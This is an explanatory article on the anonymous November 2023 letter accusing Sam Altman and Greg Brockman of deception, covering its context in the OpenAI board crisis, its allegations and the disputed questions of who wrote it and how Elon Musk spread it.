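# The anonymous letter from self-described former OpenAI employees accusing Sam Altman of deception (November 2023)

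## The firing of Sam Altman and the staff letter, 17 to 21 November 2023

On 21 November 2023, four days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, an unsigned letter to the board appeared online. Its writers called themselves "Concerned Former OpenAI Employees". They accused Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's co-founders, of deceit and manipulation, and urged the board to hold firm. Elon Musk, another co-founder, who had left the board in 2018, helped spread the letter. Nobody has publicly established who wrote it.

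The anonymous letter was the second letter to the board that week. On 20 November, most of OpenAI's employees had signed one with the opposite message, threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Altman's firing prompted both letters. The board had barely explained it, and OpenAI's corporate structure gave a handful of directors the power to carry it out.

### A company under a nonprofit's control

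Altman, Brockman, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can match or exceed people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created what OpenAI (2019) described as a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money but pay them back only up to a limit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had invested, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

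The nonprofit's board controlled this company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter, a statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. On paper, the directors could therefore make a decision that wiped out everyone's holdings if they judged that the mission required it.

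Employees had holdings to lose. In place of ordinary shares they received profit participation units, a claim on the company's future profits. No stock exchange traded these units, and according to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, an analyst's note, tender offers therefore mattered more to staff than they would at an ordinary start-up. A tender offer is an arranged sale in which outside investors buy existing holdings at a set price. One was close to completion in November 2023. (The for-profit arm has since become a public benefit corporation, a change that OpenAI's *Our structure* dates to October 2025.)

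### Five days in November

At the start of November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, the chairman. The other four were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These four removed Altman on Friday 17 November.

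The directors wrote in an announcement the same day (OpenAI, 2023) that a "deliberative review process" had led them to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They said that this had hindered the board's work and that they no longer had confidence in him, but they gave no example of his lack of candour. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but announced that he would stay in his job. Within hours he wrote to employees, "Based on today's news, I quit", as Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*. Shares in Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, fell 1.7% that Friday.

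Altman, Brockman and Microsoft spent the weekend in talks with the four directors. On Sunday night Altman was back at OpenAI's headquarters, but the board turned him down and named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, interim chief executive, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Information reported at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group, and that other OpenAI employees could join them.

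At about one o'clock that morning, Shear (2023) posted a long message on X. He wrote that the process and communications around Altman's removal had been "handled very badly". He promised that within 30 days he would hire an independent investigator to examine everything that had led up to that point and write a full report. He also promised to talk to employees, partners and investors, and to rebuild the management team. In a postscript, he wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job and that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, but he did not say what their reasoning was. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Shear threatened during his two days in charge to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, so he may have heard a reason without seeing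 much to support it.

Employees published their own letter before seven on Monday morning. Investors joined them during the day. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla called on Shear to quit, a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital worked for Altman's return, and some backers explored legal action. A person close to the negotiations told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that the directors were ready to test whether employees would actually leave. Late that night Anna Makanju, a vice president, assured staff in a memo that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning.

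Altman was reinstated as chief executive late on Tuesday 21 November, the date on the anonymous letter. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his and was joined by the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Shear took his investigation no further. Altman wrote in the message OpenAI published on his return that the three directors would instead oversee "an independent review of recent events". The law firm WilmerHale was given the job.

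### What the employees signed

The staff letter is short and angry. Its signatories told the directors that the board "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Much of their complaint was about the lack of evidence. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes a passage in which they wrote that the company's executives had repeatedly asked for specific facts behind the allegations against Altman, but that the directors had "never provided any written evidence".

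The signatories demanded that the board appoint two new "lead independent directors", that every current director then resign, and that Altman and Brockman return. They named Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had earlier sat on OpenAI's board, as candidates. The letter was inconsistent about how firm the threat to leave was. According to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the signatories "may choose to resign" and move to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, but a sentence or two later they said they would take this step "imminently" unless the board met their demands.

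The signatories reported that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This sounded reckless to people whose work and savings were in the company. Given the 2019 paperwork, it was also a fair reading of the directors' role. Their duty was to the mission, and every employee had agreed in writing that the mission took priority over their stake. That does not establish that destroying OpenAI would in fact have served the mission, and the directors did not make that case in public.

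The number of signatures rose through Monday, from around 500 when the letter first came out to more than 700 by the afternoon, according to press reports collected in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Decoder (2023) relayed running totals posted by two employees, about 650 from Lilian Weng and later 730 from Will Depue. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to people with direct knowledge cited by the Financial Times. The Associated Press, in a report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), cautioned that it could not independently confirm that all the signatures came from OpenAI employees. The totals differ slightly between accounts, but all those from Monday afternoon onward represent a large majority of the company.

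Murati and Sutskever both signed the staff letter, though Sutskever had voted to fire Altman three days earlier. In a post on X that Monday, quoted by Fortune (2023), Sutskever wrote, "I never intended to harm OpenAI", and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company.

### Loyalty, money and pressure

Many employees meant what they signed. The research scientist Noam Brown wrote on X, "This is not a civil war". He said that everyone at the company was united and that without Altman and Brockman there would be no OpenAI left to govern. Others posted the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Chelsea Voss (2023), another employee, wrote that she felt safe expressing herself to the leadership and chose to keep building with "these excellent leaders". Some people who did not admire the letter were also angry at the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team that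 worked on controlling future AI systems, refused to sign it. But he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that by Monday morning he thought the directors should probably resign, because they had lost too much credibility with the staff.

Altman and Brockman reportedly encouraged some of that anger. McCauley testified in 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that after the firing she and other directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her account is second-hand, and she was a director on the losing side. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that, as she understood it, a venture capital firm had helped to draft the staff letter, but she did not name the firm or her source.

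The case for money as a motive begins with the tender offer, in which Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The day after the firing, The Information reported that the deal was in doubt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). Shontell called it as good as dead without Altman and noted that no money had yet changed hands. The sale was back on after he returned. Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, put its size at up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. Divided evenly among 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, although other investors could also sell and individual holdings surely varied a great deal.

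Several current and former employees later told Business Insider anonymously that the threat to join Microsoft had been a bluff, according to *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, Sohail's summary of the report. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and one employee doubted that this would make up for the equity they would lose. Another said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake. Some had felt pressured to sign. These are secondhand accounts from a few unnamed people, so they cannot show how common the financial motive was. A financial interest also does not make a signature insincere, since employees who thought the firing unjust had as much money at stake as those who didn't care.

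Aschenbrenner's evidence on pressure is better because he gave it under his own name. He told Patel that he did not sign the staff letter "despite pressure to do so". By his account, few others declined to sign, and the most senior were Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike, both of whom had left OpenAI by the time of the interview. He objected that the letter did not call for an independent board, though it did ask for two independent directors. Before OpenAI fired him in 2024, officially for leaking, a lawyer asked him whether he was loyal to the company and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI's side of that conversation is missing, and he had an obvious grievance.

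From this account the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, concluded that many people had probably signed to protect themselves and that the near-unanimous count was therefore meaningless. That conclusion is too strong, because Aschenbrenner's treatment came months after the signing. Nobody who signed in November could have known about it, though they might have expected something similar. The idea that people signed to protect themselves does have some support, since a missing name is conspicuous once 700 of 770 colleagues have signed. The last few dozen signatures are therefore weaker evidence of the signers' opinions than the first few hundred.

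Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had voted to fire Altman over longstanding concerns about his truthfulness and management style, and that he changed sides when most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed", he told the court (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). So at least one signatory of the staff letter wanted Altman back without having come to trust him. The signatures are good evidence that the staff wanted the firing undone, but not of whether Altman had been candid with his directors, because most employees had no way to judge that. The signatories complained in the letter that the board would not show anyone the facts.

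### The missing explanation

People outside the company knew even less and speculated about why Altman was fired. On the first day, Robison recorded theories about how much money OpenAI was spending and about a separate investment fund that Altman had reportedly been raising. The journalist Kara Swisher had heard of a "misalignment" between supporters of the profit-making and nonprofit sides. By Monday, anonymous sources were telling Bloomberg of a dispute between Altman and Sutskever over how fast to bring AI products to market. If Shear was right, his postscript ruled out a specific disagreement about safety, and one reader replied to his post asking what the reason was.

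The directors may have had trouble explaining the firing briefly. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's 2026 testimony that there had been "no one single cause", and that she and her colleagues had spoken among themselves of "a pattern of behavior" in Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. A pattern takes longer to explain than a single incident, and it needs examples. The board published none from 17 to 21 November, and gave no details to support its one public charge, a lack of candour. The anonymous letter did give details, and its writers claimed to have seen Altman's dishonesty from the inside. A reader who had waited since Friday for the board's evidence could easily mistake the letter for it, although the writers were unnamed and did not speak for the board.

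## What the anonymous letter alleged and asked for

The anonymous letter is less than 1,000 words long. The writers made three requests of the board, listed seven allegations and gave one statistic, on how many people had left the company. They described themselves as former employees who had left OpenAI "during a period of significant turmoil and upheaval" and had since kept quiet for fear of repercussions. They attached no documents and named no witnesses.

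### The surviving copies

The letter first appeared on board.net, a site for shared text documents. That page soon stopped loading, but several copies survive. Gizmodo reprinted the letter with its date, a contact address and a short list of further reading. ☆ Yσɠƚԋσʂ ☆ (2023), a user of the discussion site Lemmy, posted a copy that opens with a note in which an archivist says someone else wrote the text. The copy in The Sociable's *Elon Musk Reveals Letter Exposing Allegations Against Sam Altman* (2023) stops at the signature. All three copies contain the same requests and allegations, with small differences in punctuation and layout.

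The letter's list of further reading differs between copies. Gizmodo's copy links to a February 2020 article in MIT Technology Review about OpenAI's secrecy and to "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", which Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel had just published in The Atlantic. The Lemmy copy has both links, plus one to a post on X by Geoffrey Irving, the only item on either list by a former OpenAI employee writing under his own name. Someone may have edited the shared document between copies, but nobody has explained the difference.

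People sometimes call the letter "Concerns over Sam Altman", but none of these three copies has a title, and it is unclear where that one came from. The closest wording is in The Sociable's introduction, which describes a "Letter of Concerns". HackerNoon used a different headline, *Elon Musk Shares Letter by Ex OpenAI Staff* (2023), so the title may be another republisher's label.

### Three requests

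The writers first asked the board to extend the investigation that Emmett Shear had promised the day before back to August 2018, when, by their account, OpenAI started to turn from a nonprofit into a for-profit. They also asked for an open call for private statements from former employees who had resigned, gone on medical leave or lost their jobs in that period. Finally, they asked the board to protect the identities of anyone who came forward.

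An inquiry into more than five years of Altman's conduct would have been much larger than the one Shear had promised, and an investigator could hardly have finished it within his 30 days. The request became moot that night, when Altman returned and Shear's investigation lapsed.

August 2018 is an odd starting point because Fortune (2023) dates the creation of the capped-profit company to 2019. A reorganisation like that takes months to plan, so the work may well have begun in August 2018, but the writers named no meeting, document or decision from that month. They also described the change loosely, since the nonprofit kept control of the new company rather than becoming a for-profit itself. Papers from the planning stage, such as draft investor terms or the new company's registration, would show whether the date is right.

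The request for private statements was the most useful of the three. An investigator who heard from dozens of former employees separately could check whether their stories matched, and could know their names without passing them to OpenAI's managers. An open call would mostly attract people with grievances, so the investigator would also need personnel files. Without waiting for the board, the writers asked former colleagues to contact them at an address on an email service designed for anonymity, and "personally" guaranteed that everyone would stay anonymous. Because the writers were anonymous too, anyone who replied would have had to trust that guarantee without knowing who made it.

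### The seven allegations

The writers introduced their list as "concrete examples of Sam and Greg's dishonesty & manipulation". Four of the seven examples accuse Altman, two concern Brockman, and one is about Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Gizmodo thought the letter might be a hoax but noted its "oddly specific details". These are mostly names of people and departments. Only one allegation includes a date, and none includes an amount of money or a project name.

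The letter's one date appears in the allegation about secret research. According to the writers, Altman demanded that researchers delay reporting progress on certain "secret" projects, which the company later shut down for not producing results quickly enough. They said that people who questioned this were labelled "bad culture fits", and that some lost their jobs just before Thanksgiving 2019, which fell on 28 November. The writers did not say whether the reports were to be kept from other teams, the board or the public. A company may have ordinary reasons not to publish early results, but hiding them from its own directors would be serious. Altman's instructions to the researchers would settle that point. The firings should be easier to check, since a list of everyone who left in November 2019 would show whether there were any. To find out the reasons, an investigator would need managers'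 notes and messages from before the decisions.

The letter also alleges that Altman told IT and operations staff to investigate employees, including Sutskever, without management's knowledge or consent. Gizmodo's summary wrongly lists Sutskever among the managers who did not know, rather than among the people under investigation. This allegation was the most obviously relevant to the board, because Sutskever was a director and had voted to remove Altman four days earlier. IT requests and account access logs could confirm it. But the letter gives no date and does not specify what the investigation involved, which could be anything from reading someone's private messages to checking a work laptop after a leak.

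The vaguest allegation is that Altman routinely and discreetly exploited the nonprofit's resources for personal goals, particularly because of a "grudge against Elon following their falling out". The two men disagree about why they fell out. Musk cited a conflict of interest with Tesla's work on self-driving cars when he cut ties with OpenAI, while Altman, according to Gizmodo, attributed the departure to Musk's failed attempt to take control. The letter does not specify which resources Altman used, such as money, staff time or computers, or what he did with them. Accounts and expense claims could reveal spending with no charitable purpose, but proving that a grudge motivated it would require Altman's own messages or testimony from someone he confided in.

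The writers' last complaint about Altman was that he made "incongruent promises" of compute, the computing power a research team needs to train and run its models, and that this caused distrust and infighting. Suppose two teams were each promised 60% of the same machines for the same months. Both promises could not be kept, and whoever made them either knew that or had not checked. If the second promise came six months later, after a change of plan, the first team might be just as angry, but it's possible that nobody lied. An investigator would therefore have to date Altman's messages to each team and compare them with the allocations in force at the time.

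The letter's most personal allegation is that Brockman used discriminatory language against a colleague who was going through a gender transition. Despite many promises, the letter said, nothing changed except that Brockman stopped communicating with this person, whom the company eventually dismissed for alleged under-performance. The letter called the result "a hostile work environment", a term from American employment law for harassment serious enough to make a workplace abusive. Gizmodo read the passage as suggesting that the company ignored complaints to protect Brockman, but the letter gave no reason for the inaction. The original messages, any written complaint, and performance reviews from before and after it could help test the allegation. Good reviews that turned bad soon after a complaint would support the letter's account, while poor reviews from before it would support the company's.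 These records also have the strongest claim to privacy, because they concern one person who may not want them public.

The other item about Brockman is hard to follow. The writers alleged that the operations team tacitly accepted "special rules" that applied to him and navigated "intricate requirements to avoid being blacklisted", but they did not describe any of the rules or explain who would do the blacklisting. Exceptions to written policy might have left a trail in emails or expense approvals, but the only evidence of unwritten rules would be the memories of people on the team. The item is also a strange example of dishonesty, because as written it describes staff putting up with a demanding boss.

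Lightcap allegedly promised to publish the documents setting out the capped-profit structure, including the profit cap for each investor, and never did. This allegation appears in a list of accusations against Altman and Brockman but mentions neither of them. Outsiders could check whether the documents had been published. OpenAI had already published the cap for its first-round investors, but that is much less than a list of caps for every investor. Confirming that Lightcap made the promise would require a message, a recording or people who had heard him.

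The seven specific complaints are about how Altman and Brockman treated their colleagues and used the organisation's resources, and none is about the safety of AI systems. Gizmodo described most of the letter as being about Altman's pursuit of profit while "only pretending to care" about safety, which is a poor summary. The writers did accuse Altman and Brockman of an "insatiable pursuit" of artificial general intelligence and of silencing discussion of ethics, but only in the general paragraphs and without examples. The Atlantic article on their reading list has a different emphasis. Willison (2023), a programmer who recommended it on his blog, thought it strongly supported the theory that the crisis grew out of a conflict between commercial speed and cautious research.

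### What an attrition rate of 50% would mean

The writers supported their case with only one number, OpenAI's attrition rate (the share of its workforce that left), which they put "in the order of 50%" between January 2018 and July 2020. They presented this as evidence that the company had pushed out "a significant number" of employees to make way for the for-profit model. They gave no source for the figure and no headcount.

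The most natural reading is that half the people employed at the start of 2018 had left within 30 months. If they left at a steady rate r per year, then (1 − r)^2.5 = 0.5, so r is about 0.24, or 24% a year. Out of 100 employees, about 76 would remain after one year, 57 after two and 50 after two and a half.

The annual rate depends on how the 50% was calculated. Companies often divide the number of departures by the average headcount, which would make 50% over 30 months 20% a year. If a company grew from 100 people to 200, with an average of 150, a 50% rate would then mean 75 departures, including some recent hires, rather than 50 from the original 100. If the writers instead meant 50% in each year, only about 18 of the original 100 would be left after 30 months. Counting interns and researchers on fixed terms would also raise the figure.

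The writers gave nothing to compare the 24% with, such as OpenAI's rate before 2018 or the rate at another AI laboratory of similar size in the same years, so the letter does not show whether 24% is high. The group that left to found Anthropic, a rival AI company, does not explain the number, because Gizmodo dates Anthropic's founding to 2021, after the period the writers covered.

A high attrition rate would still not show that OpenAI had pushed anyone out. Attrition counts everyone who leaves, so 50 departures could be 45 resignations and five dismissals, or the reverse. Even separate figures for resignations and dismissals would leave doubt, because someone who resigns after months of being ignored has arguably been pushed out, while a dismissal may be deserved. Attrition could also have risen without any pressure from Altman or Brockman if, consistent with the writers' own account, people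 who had joined a nonprofit left on principle because they disliked its new commercial direction.

The attrition period also starts too early. The writers say the transition began in August 2018, but they count departures from that January, so about seven of the 30 months come before the change that supposedly explains them. A better test would compare forced departures before and after August 2018, and check whether people who had objected to the new structure were more likely to lose their jobs. Personnel files would contain much of that information. U.Today's *Elon Musk Calls for OpenAI Ex-CEO Investigation After Receiving These Documents* (2023) omitted most of these distinctions. It reported that the company pushed people out in 2018, and presented the 50% figure as the writers' proof that the company had ousted many employees and terminated their contracts. The writers made a weaker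 claim, which the figure doesn't establish either.

### Two letters to the same board

The staff letter and the anonymous letter came a day apart and asked the directors for nearly opposite things. In the staff letter, more than 700 employees asked the directors to resign and bring back Altman and Brockman. The anonymous letter asked the directors to "remain steadfast", resist "profit-driven interests" and investigate both men. Altman could be both reinstated and investigated, and OpenAI's new board did commission a review, but it covered "recent events" rather than everything since 2018.

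The signatories of the staff letter put their names and jobs behind it, while the writers of the anonymous letter did not reveal who they were or how many, so "many of us" could mean 30 people or three. They said they feared retaliation, which is plausible for people accusing a powerful executive, but a reader cannot check that or the allegations. The signatories had complained that the board never gave them written evidence against Altman, and the anonymous writers did not supply any either.

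To explain why so many people had sided with Altman, the writers claimed that those who remained at OpenAI followed him and Brockman "blindly", out of "fear of retribution and the allure of potential financial gains" from their profit participation units. There is some evidence for both motives, including the share sale that Altman's removal had put at risk and Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of pressure to sign. But as a general explanation it is too convenient, because if employees who support Altman are frightened or greedy, and former employees who stay silent are frightened too, almost nothing either group does could count in his favour. The writers also claimed that staff were loyal "even at significant personal cost", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were motivated by money. And they overlooked employees who simply thought the board had handled the firing badly.

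The writers also claimed that Altman and Brockman had designed a governance structure that kept employees from overseeing the for-profit business, so the two could "operate with impunity". OpenAI's published 2019 arrangement did exclude people with a financial stake from certain decisions, a sensible rule because they had a conflict of interest. The claim of impunity is also hard to square with the fact that four directors had just used the same structure to fire Altman and remove Brockman as chairman. But Altman won his job back in less than a week, which suggests that the board's formal power over him counted for little once staff and investors objected.

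The two letters have little factual overlap. The staff letter was about the board's conduct since Friday. Most of the datable events in the anonymous letter happened between 2018 and 2020, years before the firing and probably before many of the staff letter's signatories joined. An employee hired in 2022 could sincerely want Altman back without knowing whether he had forced out researchers in November 2019. That gap also limits what the anonymous letter can explain about the firing. Its writers referred to "allegations of misconduct" against Altman as though the board had made some, but the board's only public charge was that he had not been candid with the directors, and none of the letter's seven allegations describes him misleading them.

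## How the letter spread and the dispute over who wrote it

It is not known whether any director received the anonymous letter. It became public on Tuesday 21 November, when a link to the writers' page on board.net appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. So many people followed the link that the page stopped loading. By then someone had copied the text to the code-sharing site GitHub, and Elon Musk sent his followers to that copy.

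### From Hacker News to Musk's followers

Musk posted the GitHub link on X at 2:48 that afternoon, San Francisco time, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID. He wrote that the letter "was just sent to me" and that it raised "concerns worth investigating". Altman got his job back late that night, so the letter had only a few hours to affect the directors' decision.

Musk wrote that the letter "was just sent to me", but he did not name the sender or claim to have heard from the writers. He linked to an archivist's copy of a page that Hacker News readers had already seen, and any of them could have sent it to him. Some readers assumed that the writers had sent it. I Like Kill Nerds' blog post *The Anti Sam Altman Side of the OpenAI Drama Is Beginning* (2023) called it odd that people writing to OpenAI's board had sent their letter to Musk, "of all people".

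The GitHub copy was gone within an hour. WIRED was told that it was removed for privacy. The person who had posted it told Gizmodo that Musk's fans had filled the comments with abuse and GitHub's trust and safety team had refused to help, so they had to take the page down. The two explanations are compatible, since someone facing abuse from strangers has good reason to want privacy. Neither involves a complaint from OpenAI or a discovery that the letter was fake, so the removal isn't evidence of who wrote it. The removal also did little to stop the letter from spreading. The next day, U.Today found that Musk's link led to an error page, but that replies to his post included screenshots of the text.

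### What reporters could establish

WIRED could not verify the letter's claims. Its sources familiar with Altman's time at OpenAI did not recognise them, and no one immediately replied from the contact address in the letter. The sources' reaction counts somewhat against the letter, particularly if they were at the company in 2019, when a round of dismissals just before Thanksgiving would have been hard to miss. It counts for less with the other allegations, because few people would have known about a quiet investigation of colleagues' accounts or a complaint about Brockman's language. The lack of a reply means very little, because the reporters were working within hours of the letter's appearance.

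Gizmodo's reporters thought the letter might be a hoax and found no evidence that it was real. The person who had reposted it told Gizmodo they had "no idea" whether it was authentic, but said the letter's authors had got in touch to thank them. If that message came from the contact address in the letter, it probably came from whoever wrote the text, but it would not show that they had ever worked at OpenAI.

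OpenAI did not immediately respond to Gizmodo, and no public reply to the letter from Altman, Brockman or the directors is known. The closest thing to a reply came after Sutskever's testimony about Altman became public in 2025, when the OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that "these claims were fully examined" in the board's independent review, according to Slashdot's *Why Sam Altman Was Booted From OpenAI, According To New Testimony*. She was responding to Sutskever's testimony, and her statement neither confirms nor denies anything in the anonymous letter. The silence in 2023 is hard to interpret, because a company replacing its board might ignore an unsigned accusation whether it was true or false, and a denial would have brought the letter more readers.

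Other outlets dropped the doubt about who wrote the letter. TweakTown's *Elon Musk shares letter by ex-OpenAI employees revealing damning allegations* describes it as "penned by former OpenAI employees" and credits another news site as its source. Saleem's *Former OpenAI Employees Allege “Deceit and Manipulation” by Sam Altman* calls the writers former employees in its headline and opening, later says the letter is "allegedly" theirs, and then returns to what "these employees" assert. On 27 November, six days after Gizmodo and WIRED had begun asking questions, The Sociable republished a HackerNoon article that attributed the letter to former employees without qualification. None of the three articles describes any attempt to check who wrote the letter. Their agreement is not additional evidence of authorship, because all three took the writers' description of themselves from the letter.

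### A different letter about an AI discovery

The day after Musk's post, Reuters reported on a different letter to OpenAI's board, which is easy to confuse with this one. Two people familiar with the matter said that several staff researchers had written to the directors before Altman's firing to warn of a powerful AI discovery that they said could threaten humanity (Reuters, carried by The Japan Times, 2023). The two sources called the letter and the algorithm behind it key developments before the firing, but said the letter was one item on a longer list of the board's grievances.

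The researchers' letter that Reuters reported on was reportedly written by current employees, and it concerned a technical result rather than Altman's treatment of his colleagues. It could have contributed to his firing, unlike the anonymous letter, which is dated four days afterwards. Anyone can read the anonymous letter, but Reuters was unable to review a copy of the researchers' letter and got no response from the people said to have written it.

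The Reuters story was itself disputed. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #39* that several sources had told Alex Heath of The Verge that it was untrue, and that a prediction market (a site where people bet on future events) put the chance that it was substantially true at 29%. Either way, the story has no bearing on who wrote the anonymous letter, because worried researchers writing to the board about an algorithm would not make it more likely that former employees wrote to the board about Brockman.

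### Musk's interest in the letter

Musk had several reasons to welcome an attack on Altman. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018 after a power struggle, according to *Elon Musk is enjoying changing the subject to OpenAI’s implosion* (Morris, 2023). OpenAI later wrote that Musk had wanted a for-profit company in 2017, had registered one, and had walked away when he didn't get majority equity and full control. OpenAI published that account while Musk was suing it, so it is one party's version, but the registration is a matter of record. In March 2023 he started xAI, a direct competitor. Its chatbot, Grok, was new that November and available only to paying users of X, so trouble at OpenAI was good for both xAI and X.

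Musk had also taken a side before the letter appeared. On 19 November he wrote that he was "very worried", that Sutskever had "a good moral compass" and did not seek power, and that Sutskever would not have taken such drastic action unless he felt it was absolutely necessary. Morris also pointed out that the crisis drew attention away from X, where large advertisers were leaving over Musk's apparent endorsement of an antisemitic comment. Fortune's *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (2023) reported that Musk was still asking what had alarmed Sutskever on 25 November, after Altman's return. The letter's allegation that Altman had ordered an investigation of Sutskever was a possible answer.

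Musk's motives help explain how far the letter spread and how people received it. Without him, it might have remained a broken link on a programmers' forum. Instead it became a story about Musk, whose name opens the headlines at U.Today, TweakTown, The Sociable and HackerNoon. His involvement gave readers who disliked him a reason to dismiss the letter, and gave his fans a reason to believe it and to abuse the stranger who had copied it. Saleem remarked that Musk, as the owner of a rival AI company, might have "a tad bit of partiality".

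Given his quarrel with Altman, Musk would probably have shared a good forgery as readily as an authentic letter, so his sharing this one is not evidence either way. He did not vouch for the letter and said only that the concerns seemed worth investigating.

I Like Kill Nerds suggested that Musk could have written the letter himself. Nothing links Musk to the text before his post, and by then Hacker News readers had already overwhelmed the original page. The letter's complaint about Altman's grudge against "Elon" flatters Musk, but people who had worked at OpenAI in 2018 would also have known about the falling-out firsthand.

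OpenAI has since accused Musk of running a campaign against Altman. According to DIGIT, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon cited a New Yorker report in 2026, weeks before the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to the report, Musk and his associates had done extensive opposition research on Altman, including tracking his flights, and had circulated the results. If true, this makes Musk's involvement in an anonymous attack easier to imagine. But Kwon was writing for OpenAI, Musk's opponent in court, and the report does not connect Musk to the writing of the 2023 letter.

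### Reasons to doubt the writers, and the replies

The simplest reason for doubt is that nobody signed the letter or attached a document to it. The blog I Like Kill Nerds concluded that "anyone could have written this letter" and complained that its details were so thin that it felt like ChatGPT had written it. The blogger also thought the tone was childish and that the writers, if real, were probably bitter about missing the money that followed ChatGPT's success.

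The letter's tone is weak evidence of who wrote it. Former employees can write badly, and resentment would be a reason to distrust their claims, but it would not show that they never worked at OpenAI. Even proof that a chatbot had produced the wording would not settle who wrote the letter, because former employees could have used one to keep old colleagues from recognising their style.

A stronger reason for doubt is that much of the letter could have come from public material. Both articles on the writers' reading list were already public, and Willison had recommended the one in The Atlantic on 20 November. Musk's feud with Altman was well known, and OpenAI had described its capped-profit structure on its website. An outsider could even have estimated the attrition rate from old staff lists and LinkedIn profiles. Someone with those sources could have written the general paragraphs without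 having met Altman.

The dismissals before Thanksgiving, Lightcap's promise and the treatment of one colleague are harder to explain in this way. They are the kind of details an insider would remember, but also the kind a forger would invent, because a few names and a date make a story more convincing and are hard for outsiders to check. The details that impressed Gizmodo therefore justify investigating the letter, but they are weak evidence that it is true.

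One former employee spoke under his own name that week. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who had worked under Altman for two years, wrote on X on 20 November that his starting assumption was strongly against Altman. He said Altman had always been nice to him but had "lied to me on various occasions" and had been "deceptive, manipulative, and worse to others", including Irving's close friends. Irving gave no examples, but he put his reputation behind the accusation, which makes it much stronger evidence about Altman than anything in the anonymous letter.

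Irving's post is less useful as evidence that the letter is authentic. It shows that at least one person who was at OpenAI in the relevant years saw Altman much as the writers did, so a group of such people is believable. But he published it on Monday, the day before the letter appeared, and the letter's phrase "deceit and manipulation" is close to his wording. One surviving copy of the letter also links to his post. The resemblance could mean that former colleagues had seen the same behaviour, or that somebody had read the post and borrowed from it.

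Chelsea Voss, whom Irving had hired in 2019 to work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), answered him the next day. She wrote that over four years Altman and Brockman had earned her trust "over and over and over again". She posted this about half an hour before Musk shared the letter. Someone asked whether she thought Irving was wrong or had just had different experiences. Irving had said that Altman treated people differently, so Voss could be sincere and Irving could still be right. Her post does show that someone who was there for part of the period the letter covers, and who was willing to be named, remembered it very differently.

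### The exit agreements

The writers' fear of "repercussions" looked more reasonable in May 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote in a letter to Altman that year that those who broke the agreement stood to lose all their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. For many people this would have been most of what they owned.

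Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, gave up his equity rather than accept such terms, according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). Altman admitted that the provision existed but said he had not known about it. Todor Markov, another former researcher, disputed this in a 2025 court filing. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes his conclusion that Altman had "directly lied to employees", which he based partly on documents that had surfaced with Altman's signature. The signature does not prove that Altman had read every clause, though a chief executive is responsible for what he signs.

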